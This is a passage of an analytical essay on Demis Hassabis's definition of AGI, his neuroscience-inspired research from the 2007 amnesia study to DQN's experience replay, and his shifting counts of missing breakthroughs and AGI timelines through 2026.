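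### Lower standards, including Google DeepMind's own

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this demanding standard without being able to invent a theory of physics, because few jobs require that.

*Levels of AGI* replaces the single threshold with a scale. It rates a system by how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them compared with skilled adults. A "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. General systems must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper argues that "competent" AGI came closest to what many people had meant by the term, and that no public system had reached it in 2023. Researchers in Hassabis's own laboratory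 therefore placed the usual meaning of AGI at the level of an average skilled adult, far below his standard.

| Standard | Whom the system must match | Physical skills | New theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, at most economically valuable work | Not mentioned | Not required |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | The median skilled adult, at a wide range of tasks | Excluded | Not required |
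| *Levels of AGI*, "virtuoso" | The top 1 per cent of skilled adults | Excluded | Unclear |
| Hassabis at Davos | The greatest scientists, artists and athletes | Required | Required |

In 2026 Google DeepMind proposed another framework, which divides cognition into ten faculties, including learning, memory and reasoning, and compares an AI system's scores with those of a broad sample of adults. It would help reveal the inconsistency Hassabis criticizes in today's systems, because a weak faculty would stand out. It is less suited to testing the creativity he demands, since a representative sample of adults will contain few people as creative as Einstein. He told Manyika that several clear examples of invention, such as a game as elegant as Go, would make a system a candidate for AGI, and that researchers would then have to search it exhaustively for flaws.

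### Scaling under different standards

Scaling alone could be enough to reach AGI under one of these definitions but not under another. If known methods improve most on tasks with plentiful examples and checkable results, more compute might produce systems that meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but fall short of Hassabis's standard. Office work includes many such tasks, whereas new theories are rare and hard to judge. Altman and Hassabis could then disagree about whether to call those systems AGI, even if they agreed about everything the systems could do.

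The premise is uncertain, because advocates of scaling expect skills learned on plentiful examples to carry over to rare ones. Hassabis told Manyika that intuition is knowledge the brain acquires through experience, "not magic," and that an AI system could in principle model it. His definition does not rule out reaching the highest creativity by scaling.

A lower standard of AGI wouldn't remove the need for a breakthrough. Ordinary employees use several of the abilities he calls missing, such as continual learning and long-term planning. An assistant that forgot every correction by the next morning would struggle in most jobs, even if it was very good at mathematics. So his claim doesn't depend entirely on the Einstein test, and an AI system might propose a brilliant conjecture before it could replace an office worker.

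### Can anyone refute the claim?

Critics can object that such a demanding standard makes Hassabis's claim hard to disprove. If AGI requires every human ability, he can respond to any success of scaling by pointing to one remaining failure, and he told Manyika that the average person can easily find things language models can't do.

The objection is weaker than it looks, partly because, before the 2026 results in mathematics were complete, Hassabis had described the evidence he would accept. He also calls the sufficiency of scaling "an open empirical question" and now expects AGI within a few years, which would be odd if he had chosen an impossible standard. A standard so low that the field has already met it has the opposite defect, because nobody could then show that existing methods were insufficient to reach AGI.

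Researchers can also test his claim one ability at a time. If a larger model learned continually without any major new idea, that would show continual learning doesn't need the breakthrough he thinks it might, whether or not anyone called the model AGI. Creativity will be harder to test, because mathematicians may disagree for years about whether a conjecture is important, and a developer could announce AGI long before they agree.

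## Neuroscience as a source of algorithms, 2007–2019

Hassabis thought AI was missing important ideas long before anyone could propose scaling language models to reach AGI, and in the 2010s he expected to find many of those ideas in the brain. In a 2018 interview, he said that after his computer science degree he had felt the field didn't have enough ideas to attempt AGI. He took a doctorate in neuroscience, focusing on memory and imagination, to learn how the brain produces abilities that nobody knew how to give a machine.

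### The 2007 study of imagination

The best-known result of his doctorate concerns the hippocampus, a structure on each side of the brain. Doctors had known for decades that patients with a damaged hippocampus struggle to recall their past. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* whether such patients could still imagine things that had never happened.

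They tested five men with amnesia, whose brain damage seemed to be limited to the hippocampus on both sides, and ten healthy men of similar age, education and verbal IQ. An examiner read out ten short cues, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. Each man had to imagine the scene and describe it in as much detail as he could, without using a real memory. Seven cues described everyday places and three described possible events in the man's own future, such as something he might do at the weekend. A card on the desk reminded him of the cue, so that patients would not fail just because they had forgotten it.

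The researchers counted the details in each description and combined the counts with several ratings into a score for richness, from 0 to 60. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy men 45.1. The patients mentioned fewer than half as many spatial details, such as one object being behind another. On a separate measure of whether the scene held together, the patients averaged 0.1 and the healthy men 3.7, and several patients said their images came in fragments. One patient repeated the task with relevant photographs, sounds and smells to draw on and did no better, which suggests that he did not simply lack material. Hassabis and his co-authors concluded that the hippocampus may provide the spatial setting that binds the details of a scene together.

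The study had only five patients, and the main scorer knew which men had amnesia. A second scorer who didn't know gave similar marks, but checked only two of the fifteen men. One patient, P01, imagined scenes as well as the healthy men. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) followed up this exception in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* by studying a second man, Jon, who had a similar pattern of memory loss. Both men had lost half the volume of each hippocampus, but brain scans showed activity in what remained. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* describes another exception and a rival theory, that patients struggle to imagine the future because imagination recombines details of past experiences. Hippocampal damage in adulthood often impairs imagination, but researchers disagree about why.

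The study interested an AI researcher because it suggested that remembering and imagining depend on some of the same brain mechanisms. If so, a program that stored its experiences in the right form might be able to recombine them to plan ahead. But the study could not show how to write that program, because studies of brain damage can show that an ability depends on a region without revealing what the region computes.

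### The argument for learning from the brain

In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on the future of AI. The forum post *some singularity summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) gives the title of his talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". Two days earlier he had said he felt it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint", according to Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). In 2012, for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, *Nature* asked four researchers whether the brain was a good model for machine intelligence, and Hassabis answered that researchers should model its algorithms. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a review he wrote with three DeepMind colleagues, sets out his argument most fully.

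The review starts from the claim that the human brain is the only existing proof that human-level general intelligence is possible. It argues that very few of the vast number of possible computer programs would be generally intelligent, so it makes sense to study the brain.

This reasoning depends on successful designs being rare, which Hassabis and his co-authors call likely but do not try to show. If many designs would work given enough data and compute, knowing about one of them would save engineers little time. The brain also shows only that its features together are sufficient for intelligence, not that any one of them is necessary.

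Hassabis and his co-authors wanted engineers to learn from the brain's goals and procedures. He has always rejected copying its wiring. Their review borrows a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that scientists can describe a brain system at three levels: the goal it achieves, the procedure it follows to achieve it, and the physical mechanism that carries out the procedure. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild share the goal of adding numbers, and perhaps the procedure of carrying digits, but the calculator uses transistors and the child uses neurons. Hassabis and his co-authors thought the physical mechanism mattered much less than the other two levels, since a computer has different strengths and weaknesses from a brain. In his 2018 interview he agreed with a comparison to aircraft, whose designers learned from birds but built fixed wings.

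According to the review, neuroscience can inspire new algorithms and validate existing ones. If researchers discover that the brain uses a method that has not yet worked in AI, a laboratory has a reason to keep working on it.

Reinforcement learning was Hassabis's main example of validation. One version, temporal-difference learning, makes a prediction, makes another a moment later, and learns from the difference between them, without waiting for the final result. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine neurons in animals respond as if they were signalling the same kind of difference. In 2018 Hassabis said this finding made him willing to place bigger bets. Without that evidence, he asked, how would a laboratory know whether to spend another two years on a method that wasn't yet scaling up?

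He added that, from a biological point of view, reinforcement learning seemed to be sufficient for general intelligence "once you scale it up enough". The dopamine evidence does not establish this, because the brain combines reinforcement learning with other kinds of learning, as he acknowledged in the same interview when he discussed how children learn. The brain's success therefore can't show what reinforcement learning would achieve alone.

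He also acknowledged that the argument was hard to apply, estimating that 99 per cent of the neuroscience literature was of no use to an AI researcher. According to the review, neuroscience has rarely given AI researchers a complete solution and has more often raised useful questions and suggested where to look for a mechanism.

### Experience replay in the Atari program

DeepMind's first major success was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described it in a 2013 paper and more fully in a 2015 Nature paper, which Hassabis co-authored. DQN received recent images of the screen and the score, but was not told the rules or which shapes were balls or bats.

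From the images, a neural network estimated a value for each possible joystick action, meaning the total future score that the action would lead to, with distant points counting for less. The program usually chose the action with the highest value. To improve its estimates, it compared each one with a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the change in score after the action, s′ is the new screen and max Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate for the best action available there. The number γ, which was 0.99, discounts later points. Suppose the network estimates that moving left is worth 4. The program moves left, gains 1 point and reaches a screen whose best action the network values at 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the estimate from 4 towards 5.95.

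Done in the order of play, this works badly. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the network trains on a long run of similar examples. If the ball stays on the left of the screen for a minute, the adjustments for that situation can spoil what the network had learned about the right. Experience replay avoids this in four steps:

1. After every action, the program stores a record of the screen, the action, the change in score and the next screen.
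2. It keeps the latest million records and discards older ones.
3. After every four actions, it picks 32 records at random from the store.
4. It calculates the target for each of the 32 and adjusts the network.

Each batch therefore mixes moments from many stretches of play. The program draws 32 records for every four it adds, so it uses each record about eight times on average.

In the 2013 tests DQN beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. The 2015 version played 49 games with the same network design and settings. It beat the best previous reinforcement learning methods on 43 and reached at least 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score on 29. To measure how much replay contributed, Mnih and colleagues trained shorter runs with and without it. Without replay, the score fell from about 317 to 10 on Breakout and from about 1,089 to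 373 on Space Invaders. DQN learned much less efficiently than the tester, needing about 38 days of play on each game, while the tester had practised for about two hours.

Hassabis remembers the project nearly failing at the start. He told a Stanford audience that for what felt like six months, though it may have been two, the program couldn't win a single point at Pong, while the company's few million dollars were running out (transcript in McDowell, 2026). He doesn't say neuroscience was why they carried on, but he thought evidence from the brain was most useful in situations like this.

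### Replay and the hippocampus

In their 2017 review, Hassabis and colleagues relate replay to a theory of how mammals learn, in which the hippocampus records new experiences after a single exposure while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays recent experiences and the neocortex gradually absorbs them. Neuroscientists have recorded patterns of activity from a learning event recurring later in both areas. The theory was meant to explain how the brain avoids a fault of artificial neural networks, which tend to lose an old skill when they train on a new one. Hassabis and colleagues call DQN's store of records "a very primitive hippocampus".

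Hassabis took this theory seriously as a guide to AGI. Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as expecting an extended version of it to remain a framework for AI research as well as neuroscience. His laboratory looked for other ideas in the same part of the brain. He co-authored a 2016 paper on a system that stored the best result of each action in each situation, then chose its next action by averaging the results from the most similar stored situations. It learned much faster than ordinary deep reinforcement learning in the early stages of a game. Another DeepMind method, elastic weight consolidation, imitated the way the brain seems to protect connections that matter for old skills.

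His own doctoral work shows the limits of this comparison. Patients in the 2007 study had trouble imagining scenes that had never happened, which suggests that a healthy hippocampus helps to recombine experience. DQN's store could only return records exactly as it had saved them, so it reproduced the simplest part of what he thought the hippocampus did and left out the imagination he had studied.

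A more serious objection is that replay was already an established technique in reinforcement learning. Long-Ji Lin, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced it under the same name in the early 1990s, in work on simulated agents and robots. He gave engineering reasons for it. Experience is hard to collect, so a program should use it more than once, and a network forgets situations it has not seen for a while. The main paper on the two-speed theory of memory came out in 1995, after Lin's work. Mnih and colleagues cited Lin for replay in 2013 and did not call it biologically inspired until the 2015 paper.

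The review's claim that theories of the brain "directly inspired" replay is therefore too strong as a history of the algorithm, though it may fairly describe how DeepMind came to use it. Hassabis and his co-author Dharshan Kumaran had both researched the hippocampus, and they may have seen more promise in Lin's technique because the brain seemed to do something similar. But that would be validation, because the algorithm already existed.

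Other entries in the review are more convincing. The table lists the review's main examples, with a judgement of what each finding about brains or behaviour contributed.

| Method | Finding | What the finding contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | Animals can learn from one signal that predicts another signal | Inspiration, and later support from dopamine recordings |
| Convolutional networks, used for images | Cells in the visual cortex filter what the eye sees and pool the results | Inspiration for the structure |
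| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | Neurons fire with some randomness | Inspiration |
| Experience replay | The hippocampus replays recent events | Support for an existing method |
| Attention in language models | Vision concentrates on one place or object at a time | A loose analogy and the name |

### Whom he was arguing against

In these years Hassabis argued mainly against three ways of building AI. One was to write human knowledge into the program by hand. He was an undergraduate when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he told the Stanford audience that Kasparov's brain had impressed him more. Deep Blue relied on rules written by experts and on very fast search. Kasparov could play it almost as an equal, and he could also speak several languages and drive a car. Hassabis concluded that Deep Blue's approach lacked something.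 He also doubted that it would work for Go, where strong players rely on patterns and intuition that are hard to write down as rules.

He also wanted to get away from narrow AI, meaning systems that do only one job. He had written such systems himself for video games.

His third target was detailed brain simulation. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland was trying to reconstruct small pieces of the cortex neuron by neuron, and IBM was developing chips that imitated networks of neurons. In 2010 he told Kurzweil Library that AGI was at least 50 years away with that kind of approach. He wanted to know how the brain gets from seeing things to having concepts, such as what a city is or how heavy an object is, and said that machine learning had no good algorithms for this.

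Hassabis did not have to argue against pure scaling, because it was not yet a well-known position with a name. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and Branwen's essay on the scaling hypothesis both came out in 2020. In *AI and Neuroscience*, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) noted that people credited recent progress to new statistical methods and more processing power, and complained that this overlooked neuroscience. They were objecting to how people explained past successes, not to a forecast that more compute would be enough.

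Hassabis also saw compute as important. In 2018 he listed the ideas on which he had founded DeepMind, including learning from neuroscience, building systems that learn and testing them in simulations. He added that the new techniques needed a lot of computing power, which graphics chips were making available. He also remarked that reinforcement learning might be sufficient at a large enough scale, which was close to a scaling hypothesis, though for a different method from the one that later succeeded with language.

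One passage in the review conflicts with the later case for scaling. It describes the brain as a set of specialised systems for functions such as memory and language, rather than "a uniform and undifferentiated neural network" that learns by a single optimisation principle. According to the passage, this insight has influenced many areas of AI. That supports Branwen's account of DeepMind as a laboratory that expected to rebuild the mammalian brain module by module. Pre-training a transformer resembles the uniform learning that the passage contrasts with the brain, since a developer trains a stack of nearly identical layers on a single objective.

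### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) made the strongest case against drawing on ideas about the mind. Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, was working at DeepMind at the time. He described a pattern he saw repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress levels off. Eventually, as compute gets cheaper, a general method that can use far more of it does much better. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seemed to keep improving with more compute.

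Sutton gave examples from several fields. Deep Blue won at chess with massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go researchers spent years trying to use human knowledge to avoid search, but programs that combined search with learning from self-play overtook theirs. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced features that people had designed. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to build in, and that researchers should build in only the general methods that can discover such complexity.

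HMAX, one of Hassabis's examples from 2010, fits this pattern. He praised this vision system, modelled on the visual cortex, as state of the art. Its first stage used fixed edge detectors. In 2012 a convolutional network that learned all of its detectors from over a million images won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and computer vision soon moved to such networks. These networks also owed part of their structure to the visual cortex, but learning from large amounts of data gave them the advantage.

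However, Hassabis and Sutton both rejected hand-written knowledge, and DeepMind's AlphaZero illustrates Sutton's two methods well. Sutton's own work also has roots in psychology. According to the 2017 review, he and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning alongside research on how animals learn, and his 1991 planning algorithm Dyna drew on theories that people reason with mental models. A researcher can therefore follow Sutton's advice and still get a general learning method from the study of animals.

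Hassabis and Sutton differ over how much structure to build into AI systems. Experience replay fits Sutton's advice because it is a general way to learn more from data and improves with more memory and compute. A separate module for imagination, modelled on the hippocampus, is more vulnerable to his criticism, since a large network might learn the same function without anyone designing it. Sutton chose cases in which general methods won, so his history does not prove that this will always happen. People also had to invent those methods, so his essay is a better argument against copying the brain's organisation than against Hassabis's present view that a new general method may be necessary.

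### How little the transformer owes to the brain

The transformer damaged the neuroscience argument more than any essay did. The review came out in July 2017, a month after the transformer, and does not mention it. It does discuss attention, and traces earlier work in image recognition to the way primates look at a scene. Their visual systems save effort by concentrating on one location or object after another instead of processing everything in parallel.

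A transformer's attention works almost the opposite way, processing all the tokens in a passage at once during training. The transformer's inventors wanted a network that could train faster on parallel hardware than existing language networks, which had to read text one step at a time. They did not present it as a model of the brain, and designing it did not require knowing how the hippocampus works. It is distantly connected to neuroscience through neural networks themselves and through the idea of looking up a memory by its content, which the review traces to work by the physicist John Hopfield in 1982.

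Hassabis has accepted much of this. On a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines in October 2023, he said that the leading AI systems were increasingly diverging from how the brain works, and that he had realised this four or five years earlier, as the scaling laws seemed to start holding (transcript, CBMM 2023). That would date his change of mind to 2018 or 2019, slightly before the scaling laws were published, so he was either going by early results or remembering the date only approximately.

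He also gave an example of what he had got wrong. Five years earlier, he said, he would have been asking how systems could learn abstract concepts, perhaps by grounding them in experience through robots or simulated worlds. "It just turns out, there is this other way to do it," he said. He compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution, an enormous resource that happened to be there. He suggested that language models may also get some grounding second-hand, from the people who rate their answers during training.

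In 2018 Hassabis listed concepts, transfer of knowledge between tasks, language understanding and the manipulation of symbols as major milestones, and said the field was a long way from all of them. Language models then made rapid progress on these, especially language, mostly by a route he had not predicted. He was right that existing systems lacked these abilities, but he underestimated how far a simple training method with vastly more text could go. He could be making the same mistake about the abilities he now calls missing.

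### What remains of the brain argument

On the 2023 panel, Hassabis still saw room for ideas from neuroscience, particularly about episodic memory (memory for specific events), but thought that "perhaps the peak of that has passed now". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks on the same panel, credited neuroscience with the basic idea of a network that learns by changing the strengths of its connections, and with smaller ideas such as dropout. But he had given up his belief of 50 years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better.

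Hassabis was more enthusiastic about using neuroscience to understand existing AI systems. The 2017 review had already proposed this under the name "virtual brain analytics". Researchers can record from individual units in an artificial network, or disable some and see which abilities suffer, much as the 2007 study compared people with and without a working hippocampus. Unlike neuroscientists, they can inspect and alter every part of the system. By 2023 Hassabis was calling for about a hundred times more research of this kind, partly for safety.

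In his 2026 interviews Hassabis still calls the brain the only proof that general intelligence is possible. In the 2010s this was his reason for expecting the brain to supply the designs for AI, but in his conversation with Manyika he used it to explain his definition of AGI. Some of the earlier expectation remains in his hope that AI systems will gain a selective memory like the brain's. He told Manyika that AGI might still need a breakthrough the size of the transformer or deep reinforcement learning, and of those two, only deep reinforcement learning owes much to the study of brains and animals.

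## What counts as a breakthrough, and how many he says remain

Hassabis described the breakthroughs that AGI may still need as "one or two" in six interviews between May 2025 and January 2026. The earliest, transcribed in Kantrowitz's *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (2025), took place on stage at Google's developer conference. In July 2025, he asked whether a run of small improvements would be enough or whether the field needed one or two big breakthroughs (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). That September, he told the All-In Summit, a business and technology conference, that he would bet on one or two, according to The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025).

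Since January 2026 he has mostly given dates for AGI and lists of missing abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* paraphrases an interview with Y Combinator, a start-up investor, in which he named four unsolved problems. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, follows his forecasts through the year. No count of remaining breakthroughs dating from after August 2026, when he stopped running DeepMind, has come to light.

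| Date and occasion | What he said remained | When he expected AGI | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | No number; reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory | Three to five years | Quoted passage |
| May 2025, Google I/O | "may require one or two more new breakthroughs" | Five to ten years | Kantrowitz, edited transcript |
| July 2025 | "one or two more big breakthroughs", as a question | 50% by 2030 | Lex Fridman Podcast, transcript |
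| September 2025, All-In Summit | "probably one or two missing breakthroughs" | Five to ten years | The Singju Post, transcript |
| December 2025, Axios summit | "one or two more big breakthroughs" | Five to ten years | Axios, direct quotations |
| January 2026, Davos | "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" | Five to ten years | Kantrowitz, edited transcript |
| January 2026, Bloomberg at Davos | "one or two breakthroughs, maybe a small handful, less than five" | 50% by 2030 | Stellar Moments, summary with quotations |
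| April 2026, 20VC | "quite a few things that are missing" | "a very good chance" within five years | Versolexis, transcript with faults |
| April 2026, Y Combinator | No number reported; continual learning, memory, reasoning, consistency | Not reported | Tom's Guide, paraphrase |
| May 2026 | No number reported | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | Axios, paraphrase |
| June 2026, Stanford | No number reported | Three to five years, give or take one | 澎湃新闻, Chinese translation |
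| October 2026 | No number reported | Two to three years | Mint, paraphrase |

### Comparing the interviews

Four of the six counts come from transcripts and a fifth from direct quotations, so there is little doubt that he said "one or two". The transcripts contain mistakes, such as "AlphaVol" for AlphaEvolve in the Fridman one and "Mass Olympiad" for Maths Olympiad in The Singju Post's, but such errors are unlikely to produce the same number every time.

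Editing is more likely to have changed how sure he sounds. Kantrowitz lightly edited both of his interviews with Hassabis for length and clarity, which may have removed some hesitation, and Dwarkesh Podcast also credits an editor for the transcript of its interview. Martin Ford, who interviewed Hassabis in 2018 for a book, let his interviewees revise their text, so Hassabis's answers there are closer to a written statement than to live conversation. A difference in tone between 2018 and 2025 may only mean that he had time to think about his wording in 2018.

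Interviewers also asked him different questions. On the 20VC podcast, Harry Stebbings asked whether continual learning was the next breakthrough that excited him most, and Hassabis replied that quite a few things were missing. Later, Stebbings brought up Yann LeCun's doubts about language models, and Hassabis put the chance that anything was missing at 50/50. The first answer sounds much more pessimistic about current methods, yet he gave both within an hour. Small shifts between interviews, such as from "may" to "probably", are therefore weak evidence that he changed his mind.

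The evidence is weakest for his most recent forecasts. The October 2026 profile quotes him directly as saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", but the figure of two to three years is in the journalist's words. Tom's Guide, The Free Press Journal and 澎湃新闻 repeat that figure, but all three took it from the profile, so they don't confirm it independently. He is quoted directly several times giving his earlier forecast of five to ten years.

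### How big an idea he means

At the Axios summit, Hassabis said the remaining breakthroughs would be on the level of the transformer or AlphaGo. TeamDay's summary of the talk shortens this to "transformer-level", which makes the standard sound higher than it was.

The transformer was a new neural network design, and most of the field rebuilt its systems around it. AlphaGo mainly combined existing techniques. It joined deep neural networks and reinforcement learning to Monte Carlo tree search, a method of exploring likely continuations that earlier Go programs had used. Deep reinforcement learning, which Hassabis paired with the transformer when he discussed the question with Manyika, was also mainly a combination of existing techniques. If a combination like AlphaGo counts as a breakthrough, the missing one could be a way of joining a foundation model to an existing planning method, which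 might not require a new architecture.

Hassabis explained the difference between a breakthrough and ordinary progress most clearly in his conversation with Fridman. He said AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's evolutionary system, was good at "incremental hill climbing". If a person gives it a precise goal, such as a faster way to multiply matrices, it can improve on the best known method step by step. He contrasted this with a leap such as the invention of the transformer in 2017. He thought it was unclear whether a system like AlphaEvolve could have come up with it, and said no system had unequivocally made a leap of that kind.

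Fridman described progress as a series of S-curves, in which a new method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as researchers use up its potential. Hassabis adopted this picture and said current systems are climbing the curve the field is already on. A breakthrough, in this sense, starts a new curve. This definition usefully separates the size of a gain from its source, so a long series of small improvements could add up to a larger gain than a breakthrough without being one.

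He doesn't always use the word so strictly. In May 2025 he told Kantrowitz that a laboratory should work on ideas "maybe six months or a year down the line", any of which might bring a tenfold leap. If each of those counted as a breakthrough, one or two would take a couple of years at most, but he was then forecasting AGI in five to ten. So those ideas were probably smaller innovations than the breakthroughs he says AGI needs, even though a tenfold gain sounds large.

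He has also said that Google's and DeepMind's research groups produced 80 to 90 per cent of the breakthroughs behind modern AI over the past 10 to 15 years. He usually cites the transformer, AlphaGo and deep reinforcement learning as examples. An exact share of 90 per cent would require at least ten breakthroughs in total. He was obviously rounding, but he must have been counting many more ideas than those three. So "breakthrough" seems to cover more ideas, and more modest ones, when he talks about the past than when he talks about the future.

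It may also take years to recognise a breakthrough. Hassabis's review of neuroscience and AI came out a month after the transformer paper and didn't mention the transformer. His December 2025 guess was about what people would find in hindsight, which allows for the same delay. One of the ideas he is waiting for may already be in a little-noticed paper.

### Why the lists are longer than the count

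Hassabis usually names more missing abilities than missing breakthroughs. At Davos, he listed at least four candidates for the one or two breakthroughs: continual learning, memory, context windows, and long-term reasoning and planning.

The two numbers can both be right because he counts ideas in one case and abilities in the other. One idea can produce several abilities, as the transformer did with translation, writing and programming. If a laboratory found a way for a model to select important new facts and store them permanently, the model would learn continually, remember better and need less text in its context window. That one idea would deal with three of the four items.

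Hassabis also leaves room for scaling to supply some of the abilities. At the All-In Summit he listed creativity, consistency and continual learning as missing, then said "maybe scaling will get us there" before he bet on one or two breakthroughs. But one idea won't necessarily supply several abilities. Long-term planning might take three ideas, and consistency might never come from any single one. He has not said which abilities he thinks the same breakthrough would supply, so listeners can't check whether one or two would be enough for his list.

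### Three ways to read "one or two"

Hassabis could be keeping a list and ticking items off, making a fresh estimate each time, or using "one or two" loosely to mean "not many".

If Hassabis were counting down a fixed list of breakthroughs, his number should fall when a lab achieves one, and he should be able to name it. Reasoning is the best test of this. In January 2025 he named it among the attributes that current models lacked. Kantrowitz later asked him whether Deep Think, a Gemini feature that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel and checks them against each other, was one of the advances he had just said AGI might require. Hassabis replied, "It's maybe part of one, shall we say?" By July he was calling systems that think before they answer "the new paradigm of the last year".

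That is the closest he comes in these interviews to saying an item has been achieved. Yet he kept his count at one or two and kept reasoning on his lists. In September he said AI still lacked the reasoning needed for the creative leaps of great scientists. "Better long-term reasoning" was on his Davos list in January 2026, and Tom's Guide reports reasoning among the problems he gave Y Combinator in April.

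He may not have considered reasoning models new enough to count as one of the remaining breakthroughs. He told Kantrowitz that DeepMind had always believed in thinking systems, and cited its game-playing programs. He said they played at about master level with search switched off and far beyond the world champion with it on. He put the difference at more than 600 Elo points, and a player with a 600-point advantage should score about 97 per cent. If he regards reasoning in language models as an extension of AlphaGo's search, it used a breakthrough he had already counted in 2016.

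The field seems to have worked through the milestones he gave Ford in 2018, such as language understanding and abstract concepts. In recent interviews he mostly leaves them out and names different ones. But he didn't give a number for the 2018 list.

His wording fits a fresh estimate better. His December 2025 guess covered only breakthroughs still to come, and a month later he told Bloomberg about breakthroughs "that still need to happen from here". Someone who makes a fresh estimate each time can give the same number even after real progress, because new gaps become visible as old ones close. For example, a language model's lack of long-term memory becomes obvious only once the model is good enough that people want to use it for months.

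The six counts cover only eight months, so the lack of a fall in his estimate is little evidence of whether he would ever lower it. If breakthroughs of this size arrive at an average rate of between 0.2 and 0.5 a year, the chance that none arrives in eight months is between 72 and 88 per cent, so we should expect a stable number over that period. Critics could fairly call the estimate worthless if it had not fallen after ten years.

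"One or two" may also be a figure of speech. In English it often means "a few", and Hassabis himself stretched it to "a small handful, less than five" when he spoke to Bloomberg. He has also chosen words for their effect, admitting to Axios in May 2026 that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare for AGI. However, he was talking about phrases such as the "foothills of the singularity", and a low number of missing breakthroughs doesn't sound especially provocative. He also said how big the breakthroughs would be, which people seldom do with a figure of speech.

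Hassabis is probably giving a fresh, loosely worded estimate that AGI needs a small number of further breakthroughs, most likely one or two and almost certainly under five. The exact number matters less than the claim that it is small. Somebody who thinks AGI needs ten new ideas disagrees with him about as much as somebody who is certain it needs none.

### His changing dates for AGI

Hassabis's AGI forecast is much older than his count of remaining breakthroughs. When he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, his co-founder Shane Legg was writing blog posts that predicted when AGI would arrive. Hassabis told 20VC that they extrapolated progress in compute and algorithms and estimated that AGI would take about 20 years, which points to 2030. Asked in April 2026 whether AGI was closer than he had thought, he said "not really" and that the field was "pretty much on track".

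That forecast came before AlphaGo, the transformer and deep reinforcement learning. Legg and Hassabis can't have derived it by counting the missing ideas, because nobody knew what those were. They assumed that algorithms would keep improving at some rate, without predicting specific inventions. Hassabis's later dates may still rest partly on this method, which would explain why they can change while his count of remaining breakthroughs stays the same.

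For most of 2025 and the first half of 2026 he kept his estimates near 2030, but his statements don't quite agree. At Davos in January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away, which would mean January 2031 at the earliest. The same week, according to Stellar Moments, he told Bloomberg that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030. If both statements were exact, there would be a 50 per cent chance of AGI arriving before his five-to-ten-year range began. He probably meant "five to ten years" loosely, as "around 2030 or somewhat later".

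The October 2026 forecast of two to three years is different because its whole range, from late 2028 to late 2029, falls before 2030. Some of the reduction is due to the passage of time. Someone who had always expected AGI in 2030 would have said "five years" in 2025 and "about four" by October 2026, but Hassabis's new figure is at least a year shorter.

News reports conflict about how far his forecast has moved, mainly because they start from different interviews. Mint compares the new forecast with three to five years "earlier this year", which matches what he said at Stanford in June. Tom's Guide starts from the five to ten years he gave Axios in December 2025. The Free Press Journal mentions longer forecasts from Davos and from a February summit in India, and calls the exact trajectory disputed. The midpoint of his range was mid-2033 in December and spring 2029 in October, so it moved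 about four years earlier in ten months. Since June, it has moved by little more than a year.

The change looks smaller over a longer period. In January 2025 he thought AGI was "probably three to five years away", which also centres on early 2029. Four months later he was saying five to ten. His dates moved later and then returned to roughly where they had been, so "nearer and nearer" describes only the second of these moves. Part of the change may come from his definition of AGI, which included physical intelligence at Davos but not in the October profile.

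### What a shorter forecast implies about the rate of discovery

Nobody knows whether Hassabis still thought that one or two breakthroughs were missing when he shortened his forecast in October. If he did, he must have expected them to arrive faster than before. The following calculation illustrates how much faster, using rates that are not his.

Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of r a year. Over t years the expected number is m = r × t. The chance of none is e^−m and the chance of exactly one is m × e^−m, so the chance of at least two is

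P = 1 − e^−m × (1 + m)

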